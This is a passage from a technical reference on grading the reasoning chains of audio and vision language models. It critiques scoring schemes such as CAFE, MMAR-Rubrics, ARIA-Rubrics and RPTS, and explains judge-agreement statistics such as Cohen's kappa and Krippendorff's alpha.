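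The human checks were fairly loose. The researchers inspected 10% of each annotator's solutions. If fewer than 10% of those failed, they fixed the faults and accepted the rest. If 10% to 30% failed, the annotator had to revise everything, and if more than 30% failed, the researchers discarded all of that annotator's work. They also inspected 10% of the rubrics and required fewer than 30% of the sample to fail. With 1,340 rubrics, up to 40 of the 134 in the sample could fail, which would suggest about 400 faulty rubrics overall. That is the limit they allowed rather than the rate they found, and some faults may be too minor to change a score.

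The judge, Qwen3-32B, reads the question, the correct answer, the reference steps, the chain and the rubric, but does not see the image. If an item fails, the judge also decides whether a hallucination was the reason. Without the image, it has difficulty catching an invented detail that doesn't contradict the reference. This may partly explain why all 14 models scored above 90 out of 100 for freedom from hallucination on the image questions, even though some earned little more than half of the perception points. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding judges that can see the image.

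Gemini-2.5-Pro, which drafted the references, also got the highest scores for knowledge, perception and reasoning. It answered 67.3% of the image questions correctly, against 70.6% for the most accurate model. Its high scores may reflect good reasoning, but a chain that resembles the reference also has an advantage in grading. Huang and colleagues treat Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores as a check on the annotations rather than as evidence that it is the best reasoner.

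### Checking perception with an object detector

For images, object-detection software can provide a second check on perception. In *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) prompted models to write about social scenes in three stages: what is visible, what is going on, and which social norms apply. They used two methods to audit the first stage in 200 chains for each combination of model and benchmark.

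In the first, GPT-5.2 splits the description into small claims and checks each against the image, answering yes, no or uncertain. The score is the share of yes answers, excluding uncertain ones. In the second, a language tool extracts the nouns that name visible things, and Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text queries, searches the image for each. A noun passes if the detector finds a match with a confidence above 0.30.

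| Model | Benchmark | Claims GPT-5.2 confirmed | Nouns the detector found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | VAGUE (still images) | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | MoMentS (video frames) | 88.1% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VAGUE (still images) | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MoMentS (video frames) | 88.1% | 71.8% |

The detector's lower figures in every row don't show that GPT-5.2 was too generous, because the two methods check different things and a detector can miss small or blurred objects. It also can't check most of what a description contains. If a chain says two people are facing each other when they are back to back, the detector finds two people and passes both. GPT-5.2 can check that claim, but it may misread the image in the same way as the model it is grading. Leaving uncertain answers out of the score also lets a description full of uncheckable claims score well.

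Both methods scored descriptions of still images as more accurate than descriptions of video frames. For still images, GPT-5.2 scored GPT-4o slightly higher than Qwen, while the detector scored Qwen five points higher. GPT-4o's descriptions contained more nouns (10.5 on average, against 7.3), so it may have mentioned more of the small things that detectors miss. A disagreement like this is a good reason to have a person look at some of the images.

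### ARIA-Rubrics

*Beyond Accuracy*, by Li and colleagues, proposes ARIA-Rubrics, a framework that tries to grade audio reasoning without a large judge model or a reference chain. The tested model has to write Perception, Analysis, Reasoning and Answer sections. Small models then compute six measures, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six.

| Measure | How it works | What it can mistake for good reasoning |
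|---|---|---|
| M1, acoustic grounding | Average similarity between each sound listed under Perception and the whole recording | A short list of obvious sounds, or a real sound at the wrong time |
| M2, coherence | Average similarity in meaning between Perception and Analysis, and between Analysis and Reasoning | Repetition |
| M3, coverage | A small language model rates how substantive each of the first three sections is, from 0 to 1, and the Answer section gets 1 if it isn't empty; the score is the average of the four | Detailed invention |
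| M4, step causality | How much Analysis and Reasoning each make the correct answer easier to predict | Reaching the right option for a bad reason |
| M5, progress | Average probability that each section logically implies the next | Circular argument |
| M6, audio vocabulary | Average similarity between each word and the closest of 417 audio terms | Piling up sound words |

M1 is the only one of the six that uses the recording. It relies on CLAP, a model that converts sounds and text into vectors that software can compare. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-Audio's chains to test whether generic words could still score well. The original lists of sounds scored 0.39. Replacing every entry with "music" reduced the score to 0.17, and using "speech" instead reduced it to 0.09. But replacing a random half of the entries with those words reduced the score only to 0.35, where simple averaging would predict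 about 0.26. So M1's score drops sharply when a whole list is useless, but it may barely change when half of it is.

M1 is also unstable. Of the nine models tested, Qwen2.5-Omni had the highest M1 score on MMAR (0.43) and the lowest on a subset of MMAU (0.19). Li and colleagues report highly consistent rankings across the two benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

M3 reads only the text. One example in its prompt, a sentence about drumming at 120 beats per minute and distorted guitar, gets full marks for detail. The same sentence could get the same rating in a chain about a recording of rain.

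M4 again has the problem that the score depends on the correct answer. It uses perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. If adding a section changes the perplexity of the correct answer by d, the section scores 1/(1 + eᵈ). A section that makes no difference scores 0.5, and one that lowers the perplexity scores more. As a result, a bad argument for the right option can score well, and sound reasoning will tend to score badly if one misheard fact leads it to a wrong option.

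M5 can miss circular reasoning and perception errors, as two chains about the accent on a recording show. AudSemThinker labelled the accent Indian without describing any feature of the pronunciation, then repeated the label as its reason for answering "India". Li and colleagues call this circular, yet it scored 0.50 on M5, about twice the model's average on that benchmark. Qwen2.5-Omni's chain, which Li and colleagues excuse for lacking knowledge of how Indian English sounds, scored a perfect 1 even though it said that the speaker had no regional accent, which a perception label would mark as wrong.

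Researchers with experience in audio or language processing rated chains from 1 to 5, and each chain received three ratings. The ARIA score had a rank correlation of 0.67 with their ratings. M1 alone had a correlation of 0.56. The correlations for the other five were not statistically significant, including M5 at 0.16 and M6 at 0.07. The paper reports 45 annotators and 450 chains in one place, and 9 annotators and 90 chains in another. The smaller figures fit the rest of the description, in which there are three groups of three people and each group rates 30 chains.

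The correlations probably rest on even fewer data points. The p-values for M1 to M5 match a sample of 18 points, the number of averages that nine models on two benchmarks would produce. If so, the study shows that ARIA ranks models in roughly the same order as people do, but not that it can distinguish good reasoning chains from bad ones.

Li and colleagues also sort models into three modes. In "reasoning", the reasoning chain leads to the answer. In "scaffolding", the chain has the right structure but empty or irrational content, and in "decoration" it has no effect on the answer. They assigned the modes by giving models misleading chains and checking whether their answers changed. The decoration label is doubtful, because when the inserted chain ended in a wrong answer, the accuracy of R1-AQA, one of the two "decoration" models, fell from 21.6% to 0.7%. R1-AQA may only have copied the answer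 at the end of the chain, but the chain clearly affected its output.

ARIA takes little compute to run, and a low M1 score could help identify clips that someone should listen to. ARIA does not replace perception and usage labels, because a similarity of 0.35 doesn't show whether a particular dog barked.

### A sample judge prompt

The prompt below is an untested example that combines these precautions. It uses two separate calls so that the judge cannot see the correct answer while it labels the reasoning.

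```
CALL 1
You will receive a question, a reference description of a
recording, and a model's reasoning without its final answer.
List every claim the reasoning makes about the recording.
For each claim, fill in these fields:

claim: copy the words from the reasoning.
perception: "correct", "wrong" or "unclear".
    Choose "wrong" only if the reference contradicts the claim.
    If the reference does not cover it, choose "unclear".
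perception_evidence: copy the words from the reference, or "none".
usage: "supported", "unsupported", "not used" or "unclear".
    Assume the claim is true. Does the conclusion follow from it?
usage_evidence: copy the conclusion from the reasoning, or "none".

CALL 2
You will receive a question, its correct answer and a model's
final answer.

answer: "right", "wrong" or "unclear".
answer_evidence: copy the model's final answer.
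```

Marking a perception claim "unclear" when the reference doesn't mention it protects a model that hears something the captioner missed. But if a model invents a sound, such as a dog barking, that claim will usually be marked "unclear" too. Someone then has to settle the unclear claims by listening to the recording, or pass them to a model from a different family that can listen to it. Any report of the results should include the share of claims that remained unclear.

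When labeling usage, the judge assumes that the claim is true, as Jacovi and colleagues' annotators do, so that a perception error doesn't affect the label. Filtering on the perception field limits the count to misuse of correctly perceived evidence.

Software can check that each quotation the judge gives as evidence appears in the reference or the chain, and reject the label if it doesn't. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the label.

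**Omissions.** These need a further comparison, between the claims from the first call and the list of required sounds prepared beforehand.

For the well chain that puts the interval at 7.5 seconds, with a reference that gives eight, the output would look like this:

```
claim: "the splash comes 7.5 seconds after the drop"
perception: "wrong"
perception_evidence: "splash 8.0 seconds after the drop"
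usage: "supported"
usage_evidence: "so the well is about 230 metres deep"
```

answer: "right"
answer_evidence: "200–300 metres"
```

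## Turning labels into scores

Comparing labelled chains requires a formula that turns their labels into scores. Two reasonable formulas can rank the same models differently.

### CAFE's four rates

Mao and colleagues count the sounds under each of CAFE's five labels and turn the counts into four rates. For three of the rates, they divide by the number of sounds the chain mentions (matched, hallucinated, misused and neutral). For the fourth, they divide by the number the question requires, which they take to be the matched sounds plus the missed ones. The living-room chain mentions eight sounds, and its question requires four.

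| Rate | Formula | Living-room chain |
|---|---|---|
| Perception accuracy | matched ÷ mentioned | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| Perception error | hallucinated ÷ mentioned | 2/8 = 25% |
| Usage error | misused ÷ mentioned | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| Omission error | missed ÷ required | 1/4 = 25% |

The first three rates add up to 75%, and the neutral mentions of the clock and the rain make up the other 25%. The judge's prompt excludes neutral mentions from the errors, but they still enlarge the denominator. Without them, the model's perception accuracy would have been 3/6, or 50%, and the two error rates would have risen to 33% and 17%. Describing the background therefore lowers a model's perception accuracy and both error rates, even when its perception is unchanged.

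Perception accuracy also depends on how the model uses what it perceives. Suppose the chain had identified the child singing but counted only adults as people. This usage error would move the child from matched to misused and lower perception accuracy from 3/8 to 2/8, even though the model's hearing was no worse.

A cleaner measure of perception is the share of mentioned sounds that are real, which is 100% minus the perception error. For the living-room chain it is 6/8, or 75%, and misusing the sound of the child as evidence does not change it.

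The model that Mao and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-Omni, an open audio model, improved much more on perception accuracy than on the share of mentioned sounds that were real. The first doubled from 31.7% to 63.5%, while the second rose from 70.4% to 76.9%. Of the 31.8-point gain in perception accuracy, about 21 points came from less misuse, 6.5 from fewer hallucinated sounds and the rest from fewer neutral mentions. GPT-4o-Audio ranks sixth of the 13 models on perception accuracy but first on the share of real sounds, at 82.8%.

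The usage error has a similar flaw because its denominator includes sounds that don't exist. If the living-room chain had included five more invented animals, its usage error would have dropped from 1/8 to 1/13. Dividing the misused sounds by all the real sounds the chain relied on (matched plus misused) avoids this and gives 1/4.

The omission rate also needs a fixed denominator. Under the revised labels, a chain that misuses the child has two matched sounds and one missed, so Mao and colleagues' formula would give 1/3. The correct rate is 1/4, because the list of required sounds prepared beforehand has four.

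The grader must also choose how to combine results across questions. Suppose one chain mentions two sounds, one of them invented, and another mentions 18, one of them invented. Pooling the counts gives an error rate of 2/20, or 10%, while averaging the two chains' rates gives 28%. Pooling gives more weight to chains that mention many sounds, whereas averaging lets a single error in a chain with few sounds raise the score sharply. Averaging is usually easier to defend, but it requires a rule for chains that mention no sounds, because they have no error rate.

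### Five criteria per question

MMAR-Rubrics, the scoring method of the Interspeech challenge, uses yes-or-no criteria rather than labels for individual sounds. For each of MMAR's 1,000 questions, Ma and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro turn the human-written reasoning chain into five criteria. GPT-4o checks a model's chain against them and gives a short reason for each verdict. The score is the share of criteria the chain meets, or zero if the final answer is wrong. The organisers preferred this method to a general five-point rubric, which they found less stable.

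The chain on the well problem that put the delay at 2 to 2.5 seconds has the right answer, so it keeps its points.

| Criterion | Verdict | What the chain does |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the echo and the splash as the key sounds | Met | Bases its estimate on the delay before the echo |
| Identifies the eight-second interval | Not met | Reports 2 to 2.5 seconds |
| Applies the free-fall formula | Not met | Never considers how long the stone falls |
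| Applies the speed of sound to find the sound's travel time | Met | Multiplies the speed of sound by the delay and halves the result |
| Combines the two formulas and selects 200–300 metres | Not met | Selects the right range without combining them |

Two out of five gives a score of 0.4, which seems too high. The formula that earned the fourth point is for a sound that travels down the well and back, but here a stone falls and only the sound comes back. With the chain's own delay, the formula gives 340 to 425 metres, which is outside the range chosen later in the chain. None of the criteria cover whether the answer follows from the chain's own numbers.

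The criteria also overlap. The third and fifth both require the free-fall formula, so a chain that omits it loses two points. Each criterion is met if the chain contains a particular item, so adding false statements doesn't lower the score. The same chain would still score 0.4 if it also falsely mentioned a barking dog.

Olev and Alumäe (2026), who won the challenge's agent track, point out that this design favours long chains full of specific claims. Each extra observation is another chance to meet a criterion. Their paper, *Multi-Source Evidence Fusion for Audio Question Answering*, describes a system in which two audio models and a set of acoustic tools gather evidence for a text-only model. That model writes up its reasoning under seven headings, covering every observation, conflict and answer option. The team did not tune the system to the scoring, because the organisers published the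 criteria only after the challenge had ended.

Their system also picks its answer first, and a separate call then writes the justification from the evidence and that answer. So the explanations that earned the best reasoning score in the challenge were written after the decision. They may be good explanations, but the score can't be used to tell how the system reached its answers.

### What the zero rule hides

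Ma and colleagues gave wrong answers a score of zero so that models would not earn points for reasoning that leads to a wrong conclusion. Applying the five criteria to the four chains from the start of this reference shows the drawback of this rule. The middle column gives the verdicts a judge would probably reach by following the wording of the criteria.

| Chain on the well problem | Criteria met | Score after the zero rule |
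|---|---|---|
| 8 s, correct physics, right answer | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| 7.5 s, correct physics, right answer | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 8 s, all of it falling time, wrong answer | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| 6 s, correct physics, wrong answer | 3 of 5 | 0 |

The verdicts on individual criteria would distinguish the physics error in the third chain from the hearing error in the fourth, but the zero rule gives both chains the same score.

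The rule also mixes accuracy into the rubric score, which appears to measure reasoning. Because every wrong answer scores zero, dividing a system's rubric score by its accuracy gives its average score on the questions it got right. The final leaderboard had 14 single models, which could not use outside tools, and 16 agents, which could combine several models and tools.

| System | Rubric score | Accuracy | Rubric ÷ accuracy |
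|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, 1st | 69.83 | 76.90 | 0.91 |
| Agent, 2nd | 66.23 | 77.40 | 0.86 |
| Agent, 4th | 64.61 | 72.20 | 0.89 |
| Agent, 9th | 60.25 | 77.10 | 0.78 |
| Single model, 1st | 65.29 | 74.00 | 0.88 |
| Single model, 11th | 47.49 | 62.50 | 0.76 |
| Single model, 12th | 38.93 | 62.60 | 0.62 |

The ninth-placed agent was slightly more accurate than the winner, but its reasoning chains met far fewer criteria. The second-placed agent had the highest accuracy and would drop to seventh if ranked by the ratio. Some of the original gaps are too small to mean much. When Olev and Alumäe reran the judge on their system, its score fell from 69.8 to 68.7, while second and third place were only 0.14 points apart.

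Ma and colleagues note that the best agent led the best single model by more on the rubric score than on accuracy, and they read this as a sign that agents reason more transparently. The rubric lead was 4.5 points, but about 2.6 of those come from the agent answering more questions correctly, which leaves roughly 2 for better reasoning chains.

Claims based on the rubric score alone have the same problem. *Audio-Mind* (2026), which describes another agent, reports that the agent scored 66.5%, against 59.6% for Qwen3.5-Omni, and suggests that the agent's reasoning chains are better. They may be, but the agent could also have scored higher by getting more answers right.

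*EChO-Agent* (2026), from the fifth-placed agent team, reports both numbers for versions of its system with one component removed, so readers can separate the two effects.

| Version | Accuracy | Rubric score | Rubric ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.0 | 63.0 | 0.887 |
| Without observation | 69.2 | 60.2 | 0.870 |
| Without evidence integration | 65.4 | 56.9 | 0.870 |
| Without verification | 69.1 | 61.5 | 0.890 |

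Removing evidence integration lowers the rubric score the most, which the team takes as confirmation that this step is central to reliable reasoning. But on questions the system still answers correctly, removing the observation step lowers the score just as much. Removing verification doesn't lower the score on those questions, so it lowers the overall score only by reducing accuracy.

### The Correct Reasoning Score

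Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-Cogito*, call this ratio the Correct Reasoning Score. It is the sum of the rubric scores divided by the number of right answers. Their model, which came third among the single models in the challenge, scores 0.87, and the model they built it from scores 0.85.

The result at the low end of the comparison is more surprising. A small model called Mellow gets 30.0% of MMAR right, barely better than random guessing, but still has a Correct Reasoning Score of 0.61. If most of its right answers are lucky guesses, reasoning chains that had little to do with the answer are meeting about three in five criteria. Some criteria are presumably very easy, such as naming the obvious sound, and others may partly restate the answer, so a score of 0.61 does not mean that the reasoning is 61% good.

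The score also has a selection problem, because it grades each model on a different set of questions, the ones that model answered correctly. A model that gets only easy questions right will have its reasoning judged only on easy questions. For example, on questions that Olev and Alumäe's system answered correctly, its chains met 91.2% of the criteria for questions about the content of speech and 80.2% for music theory. A model with similar results would raise its Correct Reasoning Score by failing every music theory question. Comparing two models only on questions that both got right removes most of this problem and needs no new grading.

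Another option is to reduce the score for a wrong answer without setting it to zero. Barrios and Jin do this in a reward they designed for training. A right answer earns a fixed bonus plus a score for its steps, and a wrong answer earns 30% of the step score. With half the weight on the answer and half on the steps, the well chain with the answer 7.5 seconds would get 0.9, and the two chains with wrong answers would get 0.09 each. This gives some credit for partly sound reasoning, but it also gives a lucky guess at least 0.5, even with worthless steps, where MMAR-Rubrics would give it zero.

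*RPTS* (Wang and Zhang, 2025) reverses the condition and discards right answers that come with poor reasoning. In its questions about images and text, a model has to agree or disagree with a statement, so guessing gets about half of them right. LLaVA-Next-7B, a small open model, answered 62% of the English questions correctly, but only 32% when a reasoning score of at least 0.5 was also required. GPT-4o fell from 86% to 84% with the same requirement. This direction is more useful for finding lucky guesses, since it leaves the reasoning scores of wrong answers intact.

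### Combining the steps of a chain

A grader that scores each step needs a rule for combining the scores. Take the well chain that hears six seconds, and divide it into five steps:

1. The splash comes six seconds after the drop.
2. The stone falls ½gT₁² metres, and the sound returns at 340 metres per second.
3. So ½gT₁² = 340 × (6 − T₁).
4. The depth is about 150 metres.
5. The answer is 100–200 metres.

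A judge that scores each step separately might give the first step 0.1 and the rest 1. In a second chain, the model measures eight seconds from the audio and calculates 260 metres, but then picks 300–400, so only the last step gets 0.1. A third chain has no clear mistake, but every step is a little vague and gets 0.8.

| Rule | Error in step 1 | Error in step 5 | 0.8 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
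| Mean | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Share of steps before the first error | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| RPTS, usual settings | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| RPTS, evidence steps only | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

**The mean** gives the two chains with a fatal mistake a higher score than the vague one, because four good steps offset a bad one. This is acceptable for measuring how much of a model's reasoning is sound, but it is a poor way to decide whether to trust a particular conclusion.

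**The minimum** scores a chain by its weakest step. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared four rules for choosing among candidate solutions to mathematics problems. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the paper adopted the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. Reasoning about a recording is often less like a proof. The minimum would give the living-room chain the lowest possible score because of its error about the dog, even though that error had no effect on the count.

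**The product** of the step scores is a poor choice if omissions matter, because every step that scores below 1 lowers it and a chain can score higher by leaving steps out. Five steps at 0.9 give 0.59, and four give 0.66. The geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) is 0.9 in both cases.

In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) measured how much the choice between the product and the geometric mean of step scores matters when a process reward model picks the best of 32 solutions. Zheng deleted one necessary step from a solution, rescored it, and checked whether the selection changed. It changed more often with the product in all 14 combinations of scoring model and benchmark, by an average of 9.6 percentage points, though the difference was not statistically significant in three of them.

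Even without deletions, the two rules chose different solutions for 121 of 500 grade-school problems and 216 of 500 harder ones when used with one scoring model. Their accuracy was nearly the same. Both chose correct solutions for 447 of the easier problems, and on the harder ones the product did so for 372 and the geometric mean for 369. Outcome grading would therefore have missed nearly all of the disagreement, although Zheng does not claim that either rule's choices are better reasoned.

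**The geometric mean** penalises a single very low score more than the mean does, without penalising length. Mao and colleagues use it for this reason when they reward reasoning steps in training. If any score is zero, however, the whole chain gets zero. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which uses the geometric mean to combine the scores of a solution's claims about an image, adds one millionth to each score to prevent this. If one claim is false and the rest are perfect, a five-claim solution gets 0.06 and a 20-claim solution gets 0.50. These results depend heavily on the amount added. Adding a thousandth instead would give the five-claim solution 0.25.

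Scoring a response by the position of its **first error** lets the grader stop reading there. But that position mostly reflects the kind of mistake. Models tend to describe the evidence before they reason from it, so a misheard sound usually scores close to zero and a slip in the final arithmetic close to one, even though either can make the answer wrong.

### RPTS and its tree

Wang and Zhang's Reasoning Process Tree Score is based on the structure of the argument instead of the order of the sentences. GPT-4 rewrites each step as a set of premises and a conclusion. The clues in the image and the text become the leaves of a tree, and each step sits above the premises it uses. A step's height h is the length of the longest path from it down to a leaf. In the well chain, steps 1 and 2 have height 1 because they draw directly on the recording and the question, and steps 3, 4 and 5 have heights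 2, 3 and 4.

Each step then gets the weight λ^|f − h|, where f is the height the grader wants to focus on and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how fast the weights shrink away from it. The score is the weighted average. Wang and Zhang mainly use f = 1 and λ = 0.9, so for the chain with the error in step 1 the calculation is:

(1 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 1) ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 3.539 ÷ 4.439 ≈ 0.80

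The plain mean was 0.82, so the tree makes very little difference at these settings. They chose λ to keep every weight above one half in trees of up to seven levels, which guarantees a result close to the mean. Setting λ to 0 has a much larger effect, because only steps at the chosen height count. With f = 1, the score then measures how well the chain reads its evidence. It is 0.55 for the chain with the misheard delay and 1 for the chain that goes wrong at the end.

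The settings can also change a real model's score. For InternVL2-26B, an open vision model, Wang and Zhang report scores from 0.65 to 0.77 for the same set of chains. The tree seems more useful for separating levels than for producing one weighted average. A larger model from the same family scores 0.79 overall, but 0.60 for conclusions it draws from images and 0.92 for those it draws from text.

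With right-or-wrong labels, most of these differences disappear. The mean becomes the share of correct steps, while the minimum, the product and the unadjusted geometric mean all equal 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. The rule for inherited errors can then matter more than the rule for combining steps. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, steps 3 to 5 count as wrong because they rely on the misheard six seconds, so only one of the five steps is correct instead of four.

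### A single number or a cross-table

Some uses need a single number, such as ranking models on a leaderboard, choosing between two versions of a model, or providing a reward for reinforcement learning. Averaging several imperfect measures can also cancel some of their errors. In the study by Li and colleagues, ARIA's overall score tracked human ratings better than any of its six measures did alone.

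The small sample makes that weak support for averaging, and equal weights can still favor some qualities over others. Across models, ARIA's measures of causality and progress correlate at 0.95, and its measures of coherence and coverage correlate at 0.92. An equal average of all six measures therefore nearly counts two qualities twice, while acoustic grounding, the only measure that uses the recording, gets one sixth of the weight.

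Models with opposite faults can also get similar scores. Barrios and Jin match a model's steps with reference steps that have similar meanings. Precision is the share of the model's steps that find a match, recall is the share of the reference steps that do, and F1 combines the two. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-32B have similar F1 scores, 0.67 and 0.65. But Gemini writes too much, averaging 17 steps with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.77, while Qwen leaves too much out, averaging six steps with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.52.

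A high F1 score also doesn't mean that a model's answers are correct. Gemma3-4B, a small open model, has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5 (0.618 against 0.612) but half its accuracy. This is probably because two statements about the same object can be similar in meaning even when one is false.

The alternative is to report the perception, usage and answer labels together. Here are invented results for two models on 100 questions each:

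| Perception | Usage | Model A: right | Model A: wrong | Model B: right | Model B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 50 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| Wrong | Correct | 12 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct | Wrong | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Both models get 68 answers right, and any score that weights perception and usage equally will be the same for both. But model A has perception errors in 40 chains and usage errors in 16, while model B has the reverse, so they need different training. The table also shows that 18 of each model's 68 right answers came with faulty reasoning, and that two answers were wrong although neither label marked an error. Those two might be due to omissions, missing facts or arithmetic slips, so the grader should count omissions separately.

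A model can reach the right answer despite making errors along the way. *Do You See Me* (2025) examined answers that Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, gave to questions about images. Of its right answers, 54.8% had no errors, 29.0% contained a perception error, and the remaining 16.2% had only errors of reasoning or some other type.

Many error analyses collect too little data to produce such a table. The judge prompt in *Seeing with You* (2026), for instance, requires exactly one main cause for each wrong answer. If a misreading led to later mistakes, the judge must choose perception even when the reasoning failed too. This keeps the totals simple, but it counts cases from the table's bottom row in the second row. Right answers are also missing because the judge labels only wrong ones.

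Cross-tables also have drawbacks. Splitting the data into eight cells can leave few chains in some of them, and a cell with four chains out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%. Someone has to decide when a whole chain counts as misperceived. If one false claim is enough, long chains will fail more often, and the living-room chain fails because of a false claim about a dog that didn't affect the conclusion. Counting only the claims that the conclusion depends on is fairer for diagnosis, but it makes the judge's task harder.

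For most purposes the table is worth the effort. Anyone who needs a headline figure can use the top-left cell, which gives the share of all questions with correct perception, correct usage and a right answer. Here it is 50% for both models. This figure gives no credit for near misses, but a lucky guess cannot raise it, and the rest of the table breaks down the other 50%.

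## Measuring agreement between judges and people

Each cell of a cross-table is only as accurate as the judge's labels. To check those labels, researchers have people label some of the same chains and compare the results. They usually report the comparison as a single number, such as 92% agreement or a kappa of 0.86, which is easy to misread.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items that two graders label the same way. It doesn't correct for agreement by chance. If 95% of steps are correct, a judge that labels every step "correct" without reading it will agree with a careful person 95% of the time.

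Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept their own overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. pₑ is the product of the two graders' shares for each label, summed over all labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a person and a judge each label 100 steps, and they agree on 90. Kappa depends on how common errors are.

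| | Each flags 10 steps | Each flags 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the step | 5 | 45 |
| Only the person flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the judge flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags it | 85 | 45 |
| Agreement (pₒ) | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement (pₑ) | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% |
| Kappa | 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80 |
| Errors the judge finds | 5 of 10 | 45 of 50 |

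When errors are rare, nearly all the agreement between a judge and people comes from steps with nothing wrong. Suppose people find errors in 10% of steps. A judge that misses half of those errors, and is wrong about half of the steps it flags, still agrees with people on 90% of steps. A judge that never flagged anything would also reach 90% agreement, but its kappa would be 0.

Sensitivity, the share of real errors that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of correct steps that it passes, describe the judge more directly. Both are 90% in the right-hand column. If the same judge graded 100 steps of which only ten were wrong, it would find nine of the errors and wrongly flag nine correct steps. Agreement would still be about 90%, but kappa would fall to 0.59 although the judge had not changed. Kappas from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless errors are about equally common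 in both.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, with missing labels and with graded scales. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between graders on the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For simple labels, a pair counts as 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. In the left-hand column above, the pool has 200 labels, 20 of them "wrong", so two random labels differ 18.1% of the time. The graders differ on 10% of steps, so alpha is 1 − 0.100 ÷ 0.181 = 0.45. For the right-hand column, alpha is 0.80. With two graders and many items, alpha and kappa are usually close.

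The usual measure of disagreement between two scores is their squared difference. For rubric scores of 0.4 and 0.6 it is 0.04, and for scores of 0.4 and 1.0 it is 0.36, nine times as much.

Some studies, such as the validation of ARIA-Rubrics, instead report a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two graders order the chains. A judge that scores every chain one point too high can still have a perfect rank correlation with people, but its alpha would be lower.

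### Agreement with itself, with other judges and with people

The Interspeech challenge organisers made three comparisons between MMAR-Rubrics, which has five criteria per question, and a single general rubric scored from 1 to 5.

| Comparison | Five criteria per question | One general rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with itself, five runs (alpha) | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini (alpha) | 0.79 | 0.75 |
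| GPT-4o with people, 50 pairs of chains | 17 agreements, 2 reversals, 31 ties | 15 agreements, 8 reversals, 27 ties |

The first row shows how repeatable the scores are, but a judge that always mistook echoes for splashes would also be perfectly repeatable. The second row shows how much the scores depend on the choice of judge, but three language models may well share a mistake. Only the third row compares a judge with people, so an alpha of 0.79 is not evidence that the scores match human judgement.

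Ma and colleagues sensibly calculated the alphas from 664 chains that all had right answers. Under the zero rule, chains with wrong answers would have scored zero whichever model graded them, and this automatic agreement would have raised alpha.

For the third row, people picked the better chain in each of 50 pairs. The five criteria gave both chains the same score in 31 pairs (62%), which is not surprising because only six scores are possible. When the scores differed, they matched people's choices in 17 of 19 pairs (89%), compared with 15 of 23 (65%) for the general rubric. With so few pairs, the first figure could be from 69% to 97% and the second from 45% to 81%. The five criteria probably reverse people's choices less often, but they are not much better at telling chains apart.

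### Checking CAFE's labels

Mao and colleagues drew 100 instances at random and had people check Gemini-3-Pro's captions and labels. The checkers agreed with 94% of the captions. For the labels, agreement was 93% each for missed and neutral sounds, 92% for matched, 91% for misused and 89% for hallucinated. The six figures average 92%.

The checkers reviewed Gemini's output instead of writing their own entries, which makes agreement more likely. If a faint beep could be a microwave or a doorbell, a checker who sees it labelled as a microwave will probably accept the label, whereas two people labelling it separately might have disagreed. Checkers can also spot a wrong entry more easily than a missing one. If the list omits the snoring, they have to notice it without a prompt.

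The 92% is also not corrected for chance, which matters most for rare labels. If the 91% agreement on misused sounds applies to every model, and people and Gemini use the label equally often, then chance agreement would be 59% and kappa 0.78 for Qwen2.5-Omni, which misused 28.7% of the sounds it mentioned. For the model that Mao and colleagues trained from it, which misused only 7.7%, chance agreement would be 86% and kappa 0.37. People and Gemini would disagree on 9% of that model's labels, which is more than the share of sounds it misused. The fall from 28.7% to 7.7% is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the 7.7% is much less certain than the 91% agreement suggests.

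Mao and colleagues also replaced Gemini with GPT-5 as the judge, but they compared the two judges' overall perception accuracy, not their labels for individual sounds. Judges can match on the overall figure and still disagree on individual labels. In the first worked case above, both graders flag exactly 10% of steps, but half of the steps they flag are different.

### VRIQ's perception judge

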